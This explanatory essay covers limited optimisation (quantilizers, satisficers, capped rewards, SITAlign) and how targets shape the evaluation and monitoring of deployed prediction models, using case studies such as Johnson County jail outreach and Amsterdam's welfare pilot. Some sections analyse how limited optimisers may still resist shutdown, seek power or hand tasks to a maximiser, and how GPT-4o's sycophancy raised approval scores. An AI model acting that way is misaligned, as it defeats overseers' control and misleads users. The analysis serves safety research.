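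Many actions are usually compatible with the target, so safety criteria can help choose among them. One criterion favours actions close to a default policy. Another, called disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future, whether through malfunction or on purpose. The potential is 0 if only one future is possible from a given state, and log 8, or about 2.1, if the agent can choose among eight fully predictable futures.

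Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimising these criteria, since they are also proxies and could fail like any other objective. They suggest choosing actions at random, with safer-looking ones more likely to be chosen. Their numerical experiments used randomly generated decision trees and measured how much computation the method needs, so they don't show whether the criteria prevent harm in a realistic environment.

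### Thresholds in language models

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that guides this process without retraining the model. SITAlign maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold on average.

At each step, SITAlign considers ten likely next tokens and estimates the final rewards by sampling how the reply might continue after each one. It then chooses token z with a probability proportional to

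(base model's probability of z) × exp[(1/β) × Σ λ_i Q_i(z)].

Q_i(z) is the estimated final value of reward i if the model chooses z, and β controls how closely the method follows the base model. The weight λ_i is 1 for the main reward. For each other reward, it is 0 if the reward already meets its minimum, and otherwise increases to bring the reward up to that minimum. Calculating the exact weights would take too long, so the method approximates them.

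To show that a threshold can be enough, the researchers scored a small model's replies for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring −12 or more to be harmless. With a minimum of −12, SITAlign beat a rival method by 22.3% on how often GPT-4 rated its replies at least as helpful as the baseline's. The rival, which maximises a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, did better on harmlessness. Raising the minimum further made SITAlign less helpful, while the gain in harmlessness levelled off.

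SITAlign still maximises the main reward and satisfices only on the secondary ones. Its minimum applies to the average score, so individual replies can fall below it. If the only two possible continuations score −20 and −8 for harmlessness, the method can choose the first up to a third of the time and still meet a minimum of −12. The evaluation also used GPT-4 both to choose the threshold and to judge the results, so any blind spot in its judgements would affect both. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces the damage from optimising a reward too strongly.

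Developers can also build the limit into training by capping the reward. Suppose good replies score up to 8, but the reward model mistakenly gives 30 to a meaningless one. With a cap at 8, training no longer favours the meaningless reply over a good one, but doesn't discourage it either. Passing the reward through an S-shaped curve that flattens near a maximum has a similar effect, without the cap's sharp corner.

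A cap works better with a penalty for departing from the base model. If the reward lies between 0 and c, and the strength of a KL penalty is β, the policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty chooses reply a with probability

π(a) = D(a) × exp(R(a)/β) / Z.

Z, the average of exp(R/β) under D, is at least 1 because the reward is never negative, so no reply can become more than exp(c/β) times as likely as it was under D. With c = 1 and β = 0.43, this factor is about ten, so the policy has roughly the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Without the cap on reward, the KL penalty gives no such limit. The result holds for the ideal policy, which real training only approximates.

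Capping the reward for each step doesn't cap the total over a long run. An agent that can earn at most 1 point per step can earn up to 10 points in 10 steps and 1,000 in 1,000 steps, so it still has a reason to keep running for as long as possible. If the cap applies to the total, the agent may instead keep taking precautions to increase its chance of reaching the cap.

An aspiration-based agent can avoid this second problem by aiming for a particular probability of success. If the target is exactly 95%, raising the probability to 99.9% would miss it. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes an agent for which each additional unit of gain matters less than the last. Such an agent still maximises expected utility, which its proponents consider an important difference from a quantilizer.

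### A satisficer may build a maximiser

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that a satisficer has no reason to stay one. If it can build a system that maximises the objective, that system will probably reach the threshold, so building it is an acceptable action. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely hand its task to a maximiser if doing so is unusual under the base distribution D. If that action has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under D, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

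Whether a quantilizer avoids delegating to a maximiser depends heavily on D, the distribution of human plans it samples from. Human engineers often use optimisation software, and many train models to maximise a reward. If a fifth of the people behind D would do so, the top tenth of plans, from which the quantilizer chooses, could all delegate to a maximiser. *Embedded Agency* also raises the concern that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own rule when it improves itself or builds another agent.

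Aspiration-based agents are partly protected against delegating to a maximiser, because a system that maximises the number of apples would overshoot the agent's target. But the agent could still delegate to a system that uses dangerous means to hit the target as precisely as possible. Designers would have to restrict delegation directly, for example by forbidding the agent to train or launch other systems.

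### Acceptable actions can still be dangerous

An agent with a threshold doesn't have to find the most extreme action, but it may still choose a dangerous one that meets the threshold. For example, an agent asked to cure cancer might reach its target by increasing deaths from another disease. MIRI uses this example to explain why a good base distribution matters. A quantilizer would be less likely to choose this plan because its base distribution, D, gives such a bizarre plan a low probability.

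The danger grows if the threshold is so high that few ordinary plans meet it. Suppose 1 in 100 ordinary plans meets a modest threshold, and 1 in 10,000 plans meets it by dangerous means. A satisficer that picks among acceptable plans in proportion to D then chooses a dangerous one about 1% of the time. If a higher threshold rules out 99% of the acceptable ordinary plans but none of the dangerous ones, the share rises to about 50%. Choosing at random is a sensible precaution only if safe plans greatly outnumber dangerous ones among those that meet the threshold.

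### Limited optimisers may still seek power

An agent can do more if it keeps running, so many objectives give it a reason to avoid shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, applies this kind of argument to a broad class of decision rules that includes quantilizers.

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. The outcomes have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and we consider every way of assigning them. A maximiser keeps running in three quarters of the assignments, because the best outcome is equally likely to be any of the four. A satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes scoring at least 3 also keeps running three quarters of the time, averaged over the assignments. So does a quantilizer whose base distribution gives all four outcomes the same probability.

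The base distribution can break this symmetry. If D accepts shutdown 90% of the time and q is 0.5, the quantilizer keeps running at most 20% of the time, whatever the scores. Designers also don't pick objectives at random, so we can't infer how likely a particular agent is to resist shutdown from a count of all possible objectives. The count does show that replacing a maximum with a threshold isn't enough to make an agent indifferent to power. Disordering potential, which Dima and colleagues describe as loosely related to power-seeking, is meant to address the problem directly.

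### The loss of performance

In April 2025, Google DeepMind said it expected limiting optimisation to reduce performance too much. The mathematics of quantilizers supports this for some tasks, because the 1/q limit applies to success as well as harm. If D solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most once in 100,000. Solving it reliably would require a q of about one in a million, and the limit on harm would then be a million times D's rate.

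The loss is much smaller when the base distribution D already succeeds fairly often. If D succeeds 20% of the time and the objective ranks successful actions first, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 succeeds every time. Limited optimisation therefore looks more practical for tasks that people or existing models can already do fairly often, such as routine programming, than for problems no one has solved. Taylor also proposed a variant that limits the agent's impact only in a restricted domain. This might preserve more of the benefit, but designers would need to know in advance which effects matter.

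*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for a limit on optimisation because developers can't tell in advance where stronger optimisation will break the link between the objective and what they want. A large loss of performance wouldn't refute this argument, but it may mean that a safe general-purpose agent is less capable than developers would like, and that developers who accept the limit will lose customers to those who don't.

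Both sides have to consider how to choose the limit. *Embedded Agency* warns that relaxing a quantilizer's limit will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the earlier example, moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 raises the average score by almost a standard deviation, while the possible harm rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Even at the higher rate, a team watching 100 independent actions would have a 37% chance of seeing no harm. Designers therefore need to set q from an estimate of D's harm and a decision about acceptable risk, because a series of good results may only mean that the rare failure hasn't happened yet.

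## How the target changes evaluation before release

A team should choose its target before it starts testing, because the same records can lead to different decisions under different targets. Depending on the target, the test may have to show which candidate scores best, whether a candidate reaches the required level, or whether it beats what the organisation does now.

### Three tests on the same records

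To find the best candidate, a team trains each one on part of its records, scores them all on records held out from training, and picks the one with the highest score. To check whether a candidate meets a threshold, the team calculates a lower confidence bound on its score, as in Thomas and colleagues' procedure, and releases the candidate if the bound reaches the threshold.

Comparisons with a baseline come in two kinds, both common in drug trials. Let L be the lower confidence bound on the candidate's score minus the baseline's. The candidate passes a superiority test if

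L > 0,

and a non-inferiority test if

L > −m.

The margin m is the largest loss the team would accept in return for another advantage, such as a system that is cheaper or easier to explain. A superiority test can also have a margin, which is then the smallest gain that counts. The team should fix any margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose one that almost any candidate would pass.

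Suppose a county can visit 400 people a year and wants to reach those who would otherwise go to jail. The visits are worth their cost only if at least half the people it visits would have gone to jail without them. The county applies its current rule and two candidate rules to last year's records and counts how many people on each resulting list went to jail. The bounds have 95% confidence.

| | Went to jail, out of 400 | Rate | Lower bound on rate | Lower bound on gain over current rule |
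|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 160 | 40% | 36.0% | – |
| Points system | 204 | 51% | 46.9% | 5.2 points |
| Learned model | 212 | 53% | 48.9% | 7.2 points |

A county that wants the best candidate should release the learned model, and one that wants an improvement can release either candidate. A county that requires a rate of 50% should release neither yet, because both lower bounds are below 50%.

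The ranking is the least certain of these results. If the two candidates were equally good, a gap of two points or more would still appear over half the time. Staff might prefer the points system because they can work it out on paper, but it would fail a non-inferiority test against the learned model with a margin of 5 points, since the bound on the difference is −7.8. That doesn't show that the points system is 5 points worse, only that 400 names are too few to rule it out. With 1,600 names and the same rates, the bound would be −4.9 and the points system would pass. The learned model would then also reach the 50% threshold, with a lower bound of 50.9%. (These figures treat the lists as separate groups of people. If the lists share many names, a comparison that takes the overlap into account is usually more precise.)

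Thomas and colleagues' reason for keeping separate test records also applies to ranking models. If a team tests 20 models that are all right half the time, each on a separate sample of 400 people, the highest-scoring one will appear to be right about 55% of the time.

### Testing in time order

Many evaluations shuffle the records and hold out a random portion, so a model can train on later records than the ones used to test it. If someone went to jail in March and again in June, the June record lists the March booking in that person's history. A model trained on the June record may already have the answer when it is tested on whether the same person will go to jail in March. Shuffling also hides drift, because the training and test records come from the same period.

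Time-ordered validation avoids both problems by recreating the conditions in which the model will be used. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, predicted who would return to jail within a year in Johnson County, Kansas. They picked a date, trained models using only what the county knew by then, and checked the predictions against what happened over the following year. They repeated this for every month from January 2013 to May 2018.

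The training outcomes also have to be known by the chosen date, which can make the training data old. A model built in January 2018 to predict jail bookings over a year can't learn from people's circumstances after January 2017, because the year that followed wouldn't be over. Schools that predict graduation have to wait much longer. Wisconsin's model for pupils in eighth grade (aged about 13) in 2020–21 learned from pupils who were in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

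Results from several years are useful for all three targets. A maximiser can see whether the model with the best average is also the best in recent years. A satisficer can check the worst year as well as the average. A team that wants an improvement can also score the baseline in each year, so that a year in which every method does badly doesn't count against the candidate.

De Unánue and Sobrino argue that institutions should always validate in time order when a model informs their actions, and that shuffling is acceptable only where the data are stable. Like other tests on past records, time-ordered validation can still miss performative effects.

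### Precision among the cases that staff can handle

If a county can visit only 100 people, the quality of the model's predictions about everyone else hardly matters. The relevant measure is precision at k, where k is the number of cases staff can act on:

precision at k = (cases among the top k that have the outcome) / k.

Recall at k divides the number of cases in the top k that have the outcome by the number of cases in the whole population that have it. If 1,000 people will go to jail and 80 of them are in the top 100, precision at 100 is 80% and recall is 8%.

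A measure of overall accuracy can favour the wrong model. One model might get 80 of its top 100 right and rank everyone else poorly, while another gets 60 right but ranks everyone else much better. The second could easily have the higher overall score, but the county should use the first.

Precision usually falls as k rises. In Rodolfa and colleagues' final test year, 82% of the 100 people with the highest scores went back to jail, compared with 46% of the more than 1,000 people in the top 5%. A threshold such as "at least 60% precision" therefore means little unless it specifies k. If the county hired more staff and raised k, the same model could fail a threshold it had previously met. De Unánue and Sobrino regard the choice of k as a political and institutional decision because it sets how much an organisation will spend on a problem.

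Precision at k also doesn't measure whether a visit helps. The people most likely to return to jail may be the hardest to help, in which case the county might prevent more bookings by visiting people at moderate risk.

### Jail outreach in Johnson County

De Unánue and Sobrino write that their example, a pretrial project, produced a smaller, fairer jail population than the court service's existing rule. The original work, which Matthew Bauman and colleagues published as *Reducing Incarceration through Prioritized Interventions* (2018), doesn't support this description. It was an earlier stage of the Johnson County project and concerned mental health outreach. The researchers compared the model retrospectively with rules they had simulated.

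In a 2017 draft, Salomon, Bauman and colleagues chose a model using its precision at 200 in the years from 2011 to 2014, looking for results that were both high and steady, and kept 2015 for the final test. Of the 200 people the model ranked highest, 102 (51%) went to jail that year. To imitate the rules of thumb an expert might use, the team trained decision trees with only one or two questions. A tree based on whether a person had been booked into jail in the past year was right 40% of the time. Adding a question about the average time between a person's contacts with public services raised this to 42%.

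If we treat the lists as separate groups, the lower bound on the model's gain over the better tree is only 0.8 points, so the model narrowly passes a superiority test for 2015. Its lead in the other years makes the result more convincing. But the size of the gain depends on what the model is compared with. The published abstract also reports 51% precision but says this is 1.5 times the precision of a baseline heuristic, which implies that the heuristic was right only about 34% of the time.

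The county didn't begin a randomised trial until May 2019. Rodolfa and colleagues divided eligible people at random into an outreach group and a control group that could still use the county's existing services. Each month, the county's crisis team tried to contact 40 people from the highest-risk tier, 40 from a middle tier and 20 from the lowest, without knowing which tier anyone was in. The table shows the results over the following year for the 508 people in the highest-risk tier.

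| Outcome | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used county mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Police arrest in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| New jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 | 0.08 |

Outreach clearly led more people to use mental health services. The effect on jail bookings is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 5. Outreach therefore fails a superiority test on bookings. It would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points, but that isn't enough for a programme that a county sets up to improve outcomes.

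The trial compared outreach with no additional outreach. It didn't compare people the model chose with people a simple rule would have chosen, so it can't show how much the model contributed. The retrospective test compared the model with simple rules but couldn't show whether outreach worked. The county would need a trial that included both the model's list and a simple rule's list to answer both questions at once.

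The control group was especially useful because the pandemic began during the follow-up year, and monthly jail bookings fell by about 40%. If the county had set a fixed target for the booking rate, it might have met it even if the outreach had no effect. The control group went through the same pandemic, so the comparison remained fair, although it may not show how well the outreach would work in normal times.

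### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for each pupil's chance of graduating on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 pupils whose outcomes were known. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

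The scores ranked pupils well. If we pick one pupil who graduated and one who didn't, the first had the higher score about 80% of the time, compared with the 86% suggested by earlier work on the system. But the scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for white pupils. Among pupils with an 80% chance of graduating, white pupils had scores of around 0.35 and other pupils around 0.6. A school that started with the lowest-scoring pupils would therefore have reached white pupils before other pupils with the same risk. The system could do well on a statewide ranking test and still rank these two groups unfairly.

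To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils with scores just above and below the cut-off for the high-risk label. These pupils were otherwise very similar, so a sudden difference in graduation rates would suggest that the label had an effect. They estimated that labelling a pupil high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6, so the warnings may have helped a lot or not at all. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cut-off, and doesn't show what would have happened if Wisconsin had never built the system.

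Perdomo and colleagues also considered a simpler baseline, in which the state directs help using only information about schools and districts. Adding pupils' own test scores and absences made the predictions slightly more accurate. But Perdomo and colleagues argue that the simpler method would have raised graduation rates at least as much, if the available help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. That may not be true of some kinds of help, which may depend on a pupil's particular problem. Still, five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and the state can identify those schools without scoring each pupil.

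The state also made it hard to learn which kinds of help worked. It advised schools to look at high-risk pupils first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave no set guidance on how to act on the scores and didn't systematically collect data on what schools did.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to replace its caseworkers in the first screening of welfare applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find a real problem in a higher share of those it investigated. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city then used it on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023.

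The Pulitzer Center reports that in the pilot, the model flagged more applicants than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation. But the city wrote in its summary on Openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to do better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people.

Accounts of the Amsterdam pilot also differ on whether it included a proper baseline. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, based on data from the city, says the model completely replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register, where the Dutch government lists such systems, describes staff checking the applications the model flagged, which is not an independent screening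 of every application. If the city ran no parallel screening, it could compare the pilot only with earlier applications, which may have been different.

The mix of cases in the training data may explain some of the disappointing performance. Lighthouse Reports found that over half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If a model flags 70% of the applications that need investigating and 20% of those that don't, 78% of its flags are correct when half of all applications need investigating. When only 7% do, 21% of its flags are correct, even though the model distinguishes the two kinds equally well. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city could have reduced the number of wrongful flags by raising the score at which the model flagged someone.

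The bias was harder to fix. The first version of the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data, which removed most of that gap in tests. But in the pilot, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

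In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. Certainty was a fixed requirement that no pilot could have met, since a finite number of cases can't provide it. The city could instead have set a limit on the difference between groups and tested whether the model stayed within it.

A baseline comparison might have led to a different decision. The city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so dropping the model meant returning to a process with a similar bias. The city may still have had good reason to drop the model. If the journalists are right that it led to more investigations without choosing them any better, it also failed at the city's main aim. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus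 €35,000 for a consultancy.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. Before the release, it had run standard ability and safety tests, asked experts to try the model, and measured engagement and thumbs-up ratings in A/B tests, according to the newsletter Interconnects.

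In its review of the failure, OpenAI wrote that the automated tests generally looked good and that the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. FXStreet (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it went ahead with the release because of the positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong call.

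The update seems to have done well against its baseline, but the earlier experiments with user approval showed that flattery can raise the measures used. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked the update. The company needed a separate test of sycophancy, which might not have been expensive. Suppose it had written 1,000 prompts in which the user was wrong, and the old model agreed with the user in 100 of them and the new one in 160. That is an increase of 6 percentage points, with an upper confidence bound of 8.5. If OpenAI had allowed an increase of at most 2 points, the new model would have failed, however much users liked it.

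OpenAI decided to test for behaviour problems as it would for any safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). Fast Feed's *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update* reports that the company also planned to make expert testers' impressions a formal part of the process and let volunteers try new models before a full launch. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would also give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when training on feedback.

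Treating sycophancy as a safety risk is the most useful of these changes to the tests, provided a bad result can stop a release. A trial with volunteers is less likely to catch sycophancy if the company again looks mainly at whether they like the model. Experts can notice problems that nobody has thought to measure, but someone has to decide how strong their doubts must be to outweigh good scores.

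### What it costs to stop at a pass mark

If a team can release any model that passes evaluation, it may stop looking for a better one. Whether this matters depends on how much better the next model would be, how many decisions it would affect, and how long it would take to build.

In the example of the 400 visits, the points system reaches 44 more people a year who are heading for jail than the current rule does, and the learned model reaches another 8. If the points system is ready now and the learned model needs another year of work, waiting for the learned model means missing 44 people in the first year. At 8 extra people a year, the learned model would take five and a half years to make up for this. The county can avoid the delay by using the pass mark only to decide when to release a model, so that it can release the points system now and keep working on the learned model.

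Once a model passes, developers may no longer feel pressure to keep searching. One safeguard is to rank all the candidates anyway and report how far the released model falls short of the best one. In the 2017 draft, stopping at the two-question tree would have meant reaching 84 rather than 102 of the people who went to jail. The trial's uncertain estimate suggests that outreach prevents about 7% of bookings (3.7 out of 51). At that rate, reaching the extra 18 people would keep about one more person out of jail each year. The benefit in jail time could be greater, because the people the model correctly identified spent 37% more days in jail than those the tree found.

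Testing more models can also bring little improvement. Rodolfa and colleagues stopped testing four types of model because they saw no gain from them. Their chosen model was 12% more precise than ranking people by their jail bookings in the previous year, or about 82 correct names in 100 instead of 73. Wisconsin trained new models every year, but better evidence on which kinds of help kept pupils in school would probably have been more useful than another gain in accuracy.

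Ending the search for a better model forgoes much more when a system makes millions of decisions. An improvement of 2 percentage points affects 8 people out of 400, but 20,000 out of a million, and a large company can usually afford to keep looking. A small county may have a better use for the money. If it keeps the points system and pays for about 20 more visits a year, it can reach roughly 8 extra people, as many as the learned model would have found, even if only 40% of the additional names are correct.

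## How the target changes monitoring and retraining

What a team needs to monitor after a release depends on its target. A team that maximises needs to know whether another model would now do better. A team with a threshold needs to know whether its model still meets it, and a team that wants to improve on an old practice needs to know how that practice would perform today. Teams ordinarily monitor a model by comparing its predictions with what happened next, which does not directly measure any of these things. They then take a fall in accuracy as a reason to retrain, which can be a mistake when people act on the predictions.

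### Accuracy after release

A readmission model seems too pessimistic when the follow-up care it prompts succeeds, and the same can happen with epidemic forecasts. *Performative paternalism* gives the example of people keeping their distance as a pandemic gets worse, in ways the modellers hadn't anticipated. A forecast of how many critical-care beds a country will need can then look badly wrong because people acted on it.

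Harmful models can look accurate for a similar reason, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). In their example, a cancer centre wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It trains a model to predict patients' six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to those with the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre stops treating the patients it was helping most. More of them then die, as predicted, so the model looks accurate.

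The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model scores a random person who has the outcome higher than a random person who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. If everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group still survive, but only 20 of the fast-growing group do. Suppose also that a hospital has 100 high-risk patients, of whom 40 would be readmitted, and 100 low-risk patients, of whom 10 would be. Phoning the high-risk patients halves their readmissions to 20.

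| | Bad outcomes before | Bad outcomes after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting radiotherapy | 100 deaths | 120 deaths | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Follow-up calls | 50 readmissions | 30 readmissions | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A rule that withdraws any model whose AUC falls would keep the harmful model and drop the helpful one. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, some harmful deployments raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even though the treatment was beneficial on average.

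Someone who knows the earlier treatment policy can sometimes interpret the change correctly. If a hospital used to treat everyone and now withholds treatment from people with a poor outlook, a higher AUC indicates harm. If it used to treat no one and now treats people at high risk, a lower AUC indicates benefit. These rules assume the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same, so they are only a guide to what might be happening.

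Calibration is more informative here because the forecasts for the affected group are wrong by 20 percentage points in both examples. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after release only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment has no effect. If a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after release, that is therefore a sign that it isn't helping anyone decide. Poor calibration after release shows that something has changed, but the cause could be drift.

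### Losing sight of the alternative

Once every patient gets a score, nobody can observe what would have happened without one. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model used to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the model gives people who have had stem-cell transplants less than a 10% chance of survival, the hospital stops offering them ECMO, and fewer of them may survive. ECMO might later improve enough to save many of them, but the hospital's records wouldn't show it. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, examine a similar problem with coma patients. When doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis, the patient dies, and nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

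The baseline disappears in the same way once the model has replaced the old practice, unless some cases still follow the old practice. Last year's figures are a poor substitute if conditions have changed, as they did in Johnson County during the pandemic.

Retraining on the new records also builds the old model's effects into the new one. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that makes emergency admissions more likely. Suppose 20% of patients who take it need emergency care, compared with 10% of similar patients who don't. The first model detects this, and doctors take 80% of the patients off the drug. Among everyone who was taking it when the model scored them, the admission rate falls to 12%. A model trained on these records will rate the drug as almost harmless, and doctors who trust it may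 leave patients on the drug at a true risk of 20%.

Liley and colleagues show that if staff respond strongly enough to the scores, repeated retraining ends up alternating between two forecasts. They also show that a better training method can produce a model that seems less accurate than the last one, so an organisation might reject a good update.

Even a stable score can be misleading. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a person whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat people in proportion to their scores, retraining might settle on a score of 30%, which leads to moderate treatment and a real risk of 30%. The score is accurate, but it doesn't show that the person's risk would be 50% without treatment or that more treatment could lower it to 10%.

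### Holding some people out

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of people whom the model doesn't score. Doctors treat them according to ordinary best practice, and engineers train the next model only on their records, so that it estimates people's risk in the absence of a score. Comparing the holdout's outcomes with everyone else's also shows whether the model is still helping. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace the holdout, since the score may be the reason doctors left them untreated.

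People in the holdout lose the benefit of the score, but if there are too few of them, the next model will be worse for everyone else. For N people, of whom n are in the holdout, the expected number of bad outcomes is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the rate without a score and k₂(n) is the rate with a score trained on n people.

Suppose a health service has 100,000 patients to divide between a holdout, on which it trains a score, and a group whose care will use that score. Without a score, 5% of patients return to hospital. With a score trained on n patients, the proportion who return is 0.04 + 10/n.

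| Patients held out | Readmissions in the holdout | Readmissions among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| 2,500 | 125 | 4,290 | 4,415 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 3,690 | 4,190 |
| 17,500 | 875 | 3,347 | 4,222 |

The best holdout size is 10,000 patients. Holding out 7,500 too few adds 225 readmissions, while holding out 7,500 too many adds 32, which fits Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' advice to err on the large side. With this kind of learning curve, the best size grows with the square root of the number of patients. A service with 400,000 patients should hold out 20,000, or 5%, but a hospital with 5,000 would have to hold out about 2,240, or 45%. Small hospitals with similar patients would do better to share a holdout.

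Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated a best holdout size of 10,271, or about 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions, gave 13,313. They didn't have the original patient data, so they estimated the learning curve from synthetic records.

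In the health service example, about 90 of the 10,000 people in the holdout return to hospital but would have stayed well with a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be worse, because the whole population then gets less accurate scores. This argument is easier to accept when the outcome is mild and ordinary care is good, as with tooth decay. It fails if leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable. Holding people out also puts some patients at higher risk for the benefit of others, although they lose only the score and doctors can still treat them. Drawing a new random group each time at least spreads the burden.

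Doctors may learn from the model which patients to worry about and apply this to patients in the holdout, which would make the model seem less useful than it is. One way to avoid this is to randomise which doctors or clinics have access to the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, in the 2023 preprint of their paper, call such a trial the best way to show that a model is safe to deploy.

A staggered rollout, in which clinics adopt the model in random order, gives similar information until the last clinic adopts it, because the clinics still waiting show what happens without the model. Early results can also be unrepresentative. Rodemann and colleagues consider the worst case, in which people in the pilot confirm the model's predictions and the wider population defies them. In their example, a navigation company tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay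 Area. From the share of pilot drivers who change their route because of the predictions, the company can calculate a limit on the model's error in the wider area.

### Correcting for the model's effects

If a holdout isn't possible, engineers can try to separate the model's effects from the rest of the data. Fybish and Susnjak describe a healthcare monitoring framework by Jean Feng and colleagues that uses conditional metrics, which measure performance within particular groups instead of across all patients.

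For example, suppose nurses try to phone 100 patients with a forecast risk of 40% and reach 80 of them. Only 24 return, so the forecast looks much too high. But the nurses' notes show that 16 of the 80 they reached returned (20%), compared with 8 of the 20 they missed (40%). The forecast therefore seems right for patients who don't get a call. This assumes that the patients the nurses missed were no sicker than the others. If people who don't answer the phone tend to be in worse health, the average risk without a call was below 40% and the model needs correcting. Fybish and Susnjak note that the framework relies on strong causal assumptions and may require studies before monitoring can begin.

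Liley and colleagues suggest two other ways to avoid the bias. Engineers can model the whole process, including how staff respond to a score, but this usually requires measuring patients again after treatment. Alternatively, the organisation can specify exactly what staff should do for each score, which makes the effects easier to calculate but leaves less room for professional judgement. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that records of treatment are enough in complicated settings, because it is hard to tell how much a score influenced each decision.

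It would also help to know whether the model or drift caused a change in the data. The CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection method is designed to distinguish the two, but Fybish and Susnjak point out that it requires deliberately misclassifying some cases. Giving a patient a score that the hospital knows is wrong would be harder to defend than giving no score.

### Learning only from accepted cases

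A bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, a problem researchers call selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of parameters allows. This can happen even if applicants don't react to the model.

The proof uses an example with two kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay. The model scores each applicant's chance of repaying and has one parameter, which can't be negative. Raising it increases the score of the first kind, who make up a tenth of applicants, and lowers the score of the second kind by the same amount. With data on everyone, the best setting is zero, which gives both kinds a score of 50%. But if the bank starts with the parameter slightly above zero and lends only to people who score at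 least 50%, it sees only the first kind. They all repay, so retraining raises the parameter to its maximum. If that is 5, the first kind will score 99.3% and the second 0.7%. The model will be almost perfectly accurate on the bank's own records, and no threshold on repayments would reveal that the bank is turning away nine good borrowers in ten.

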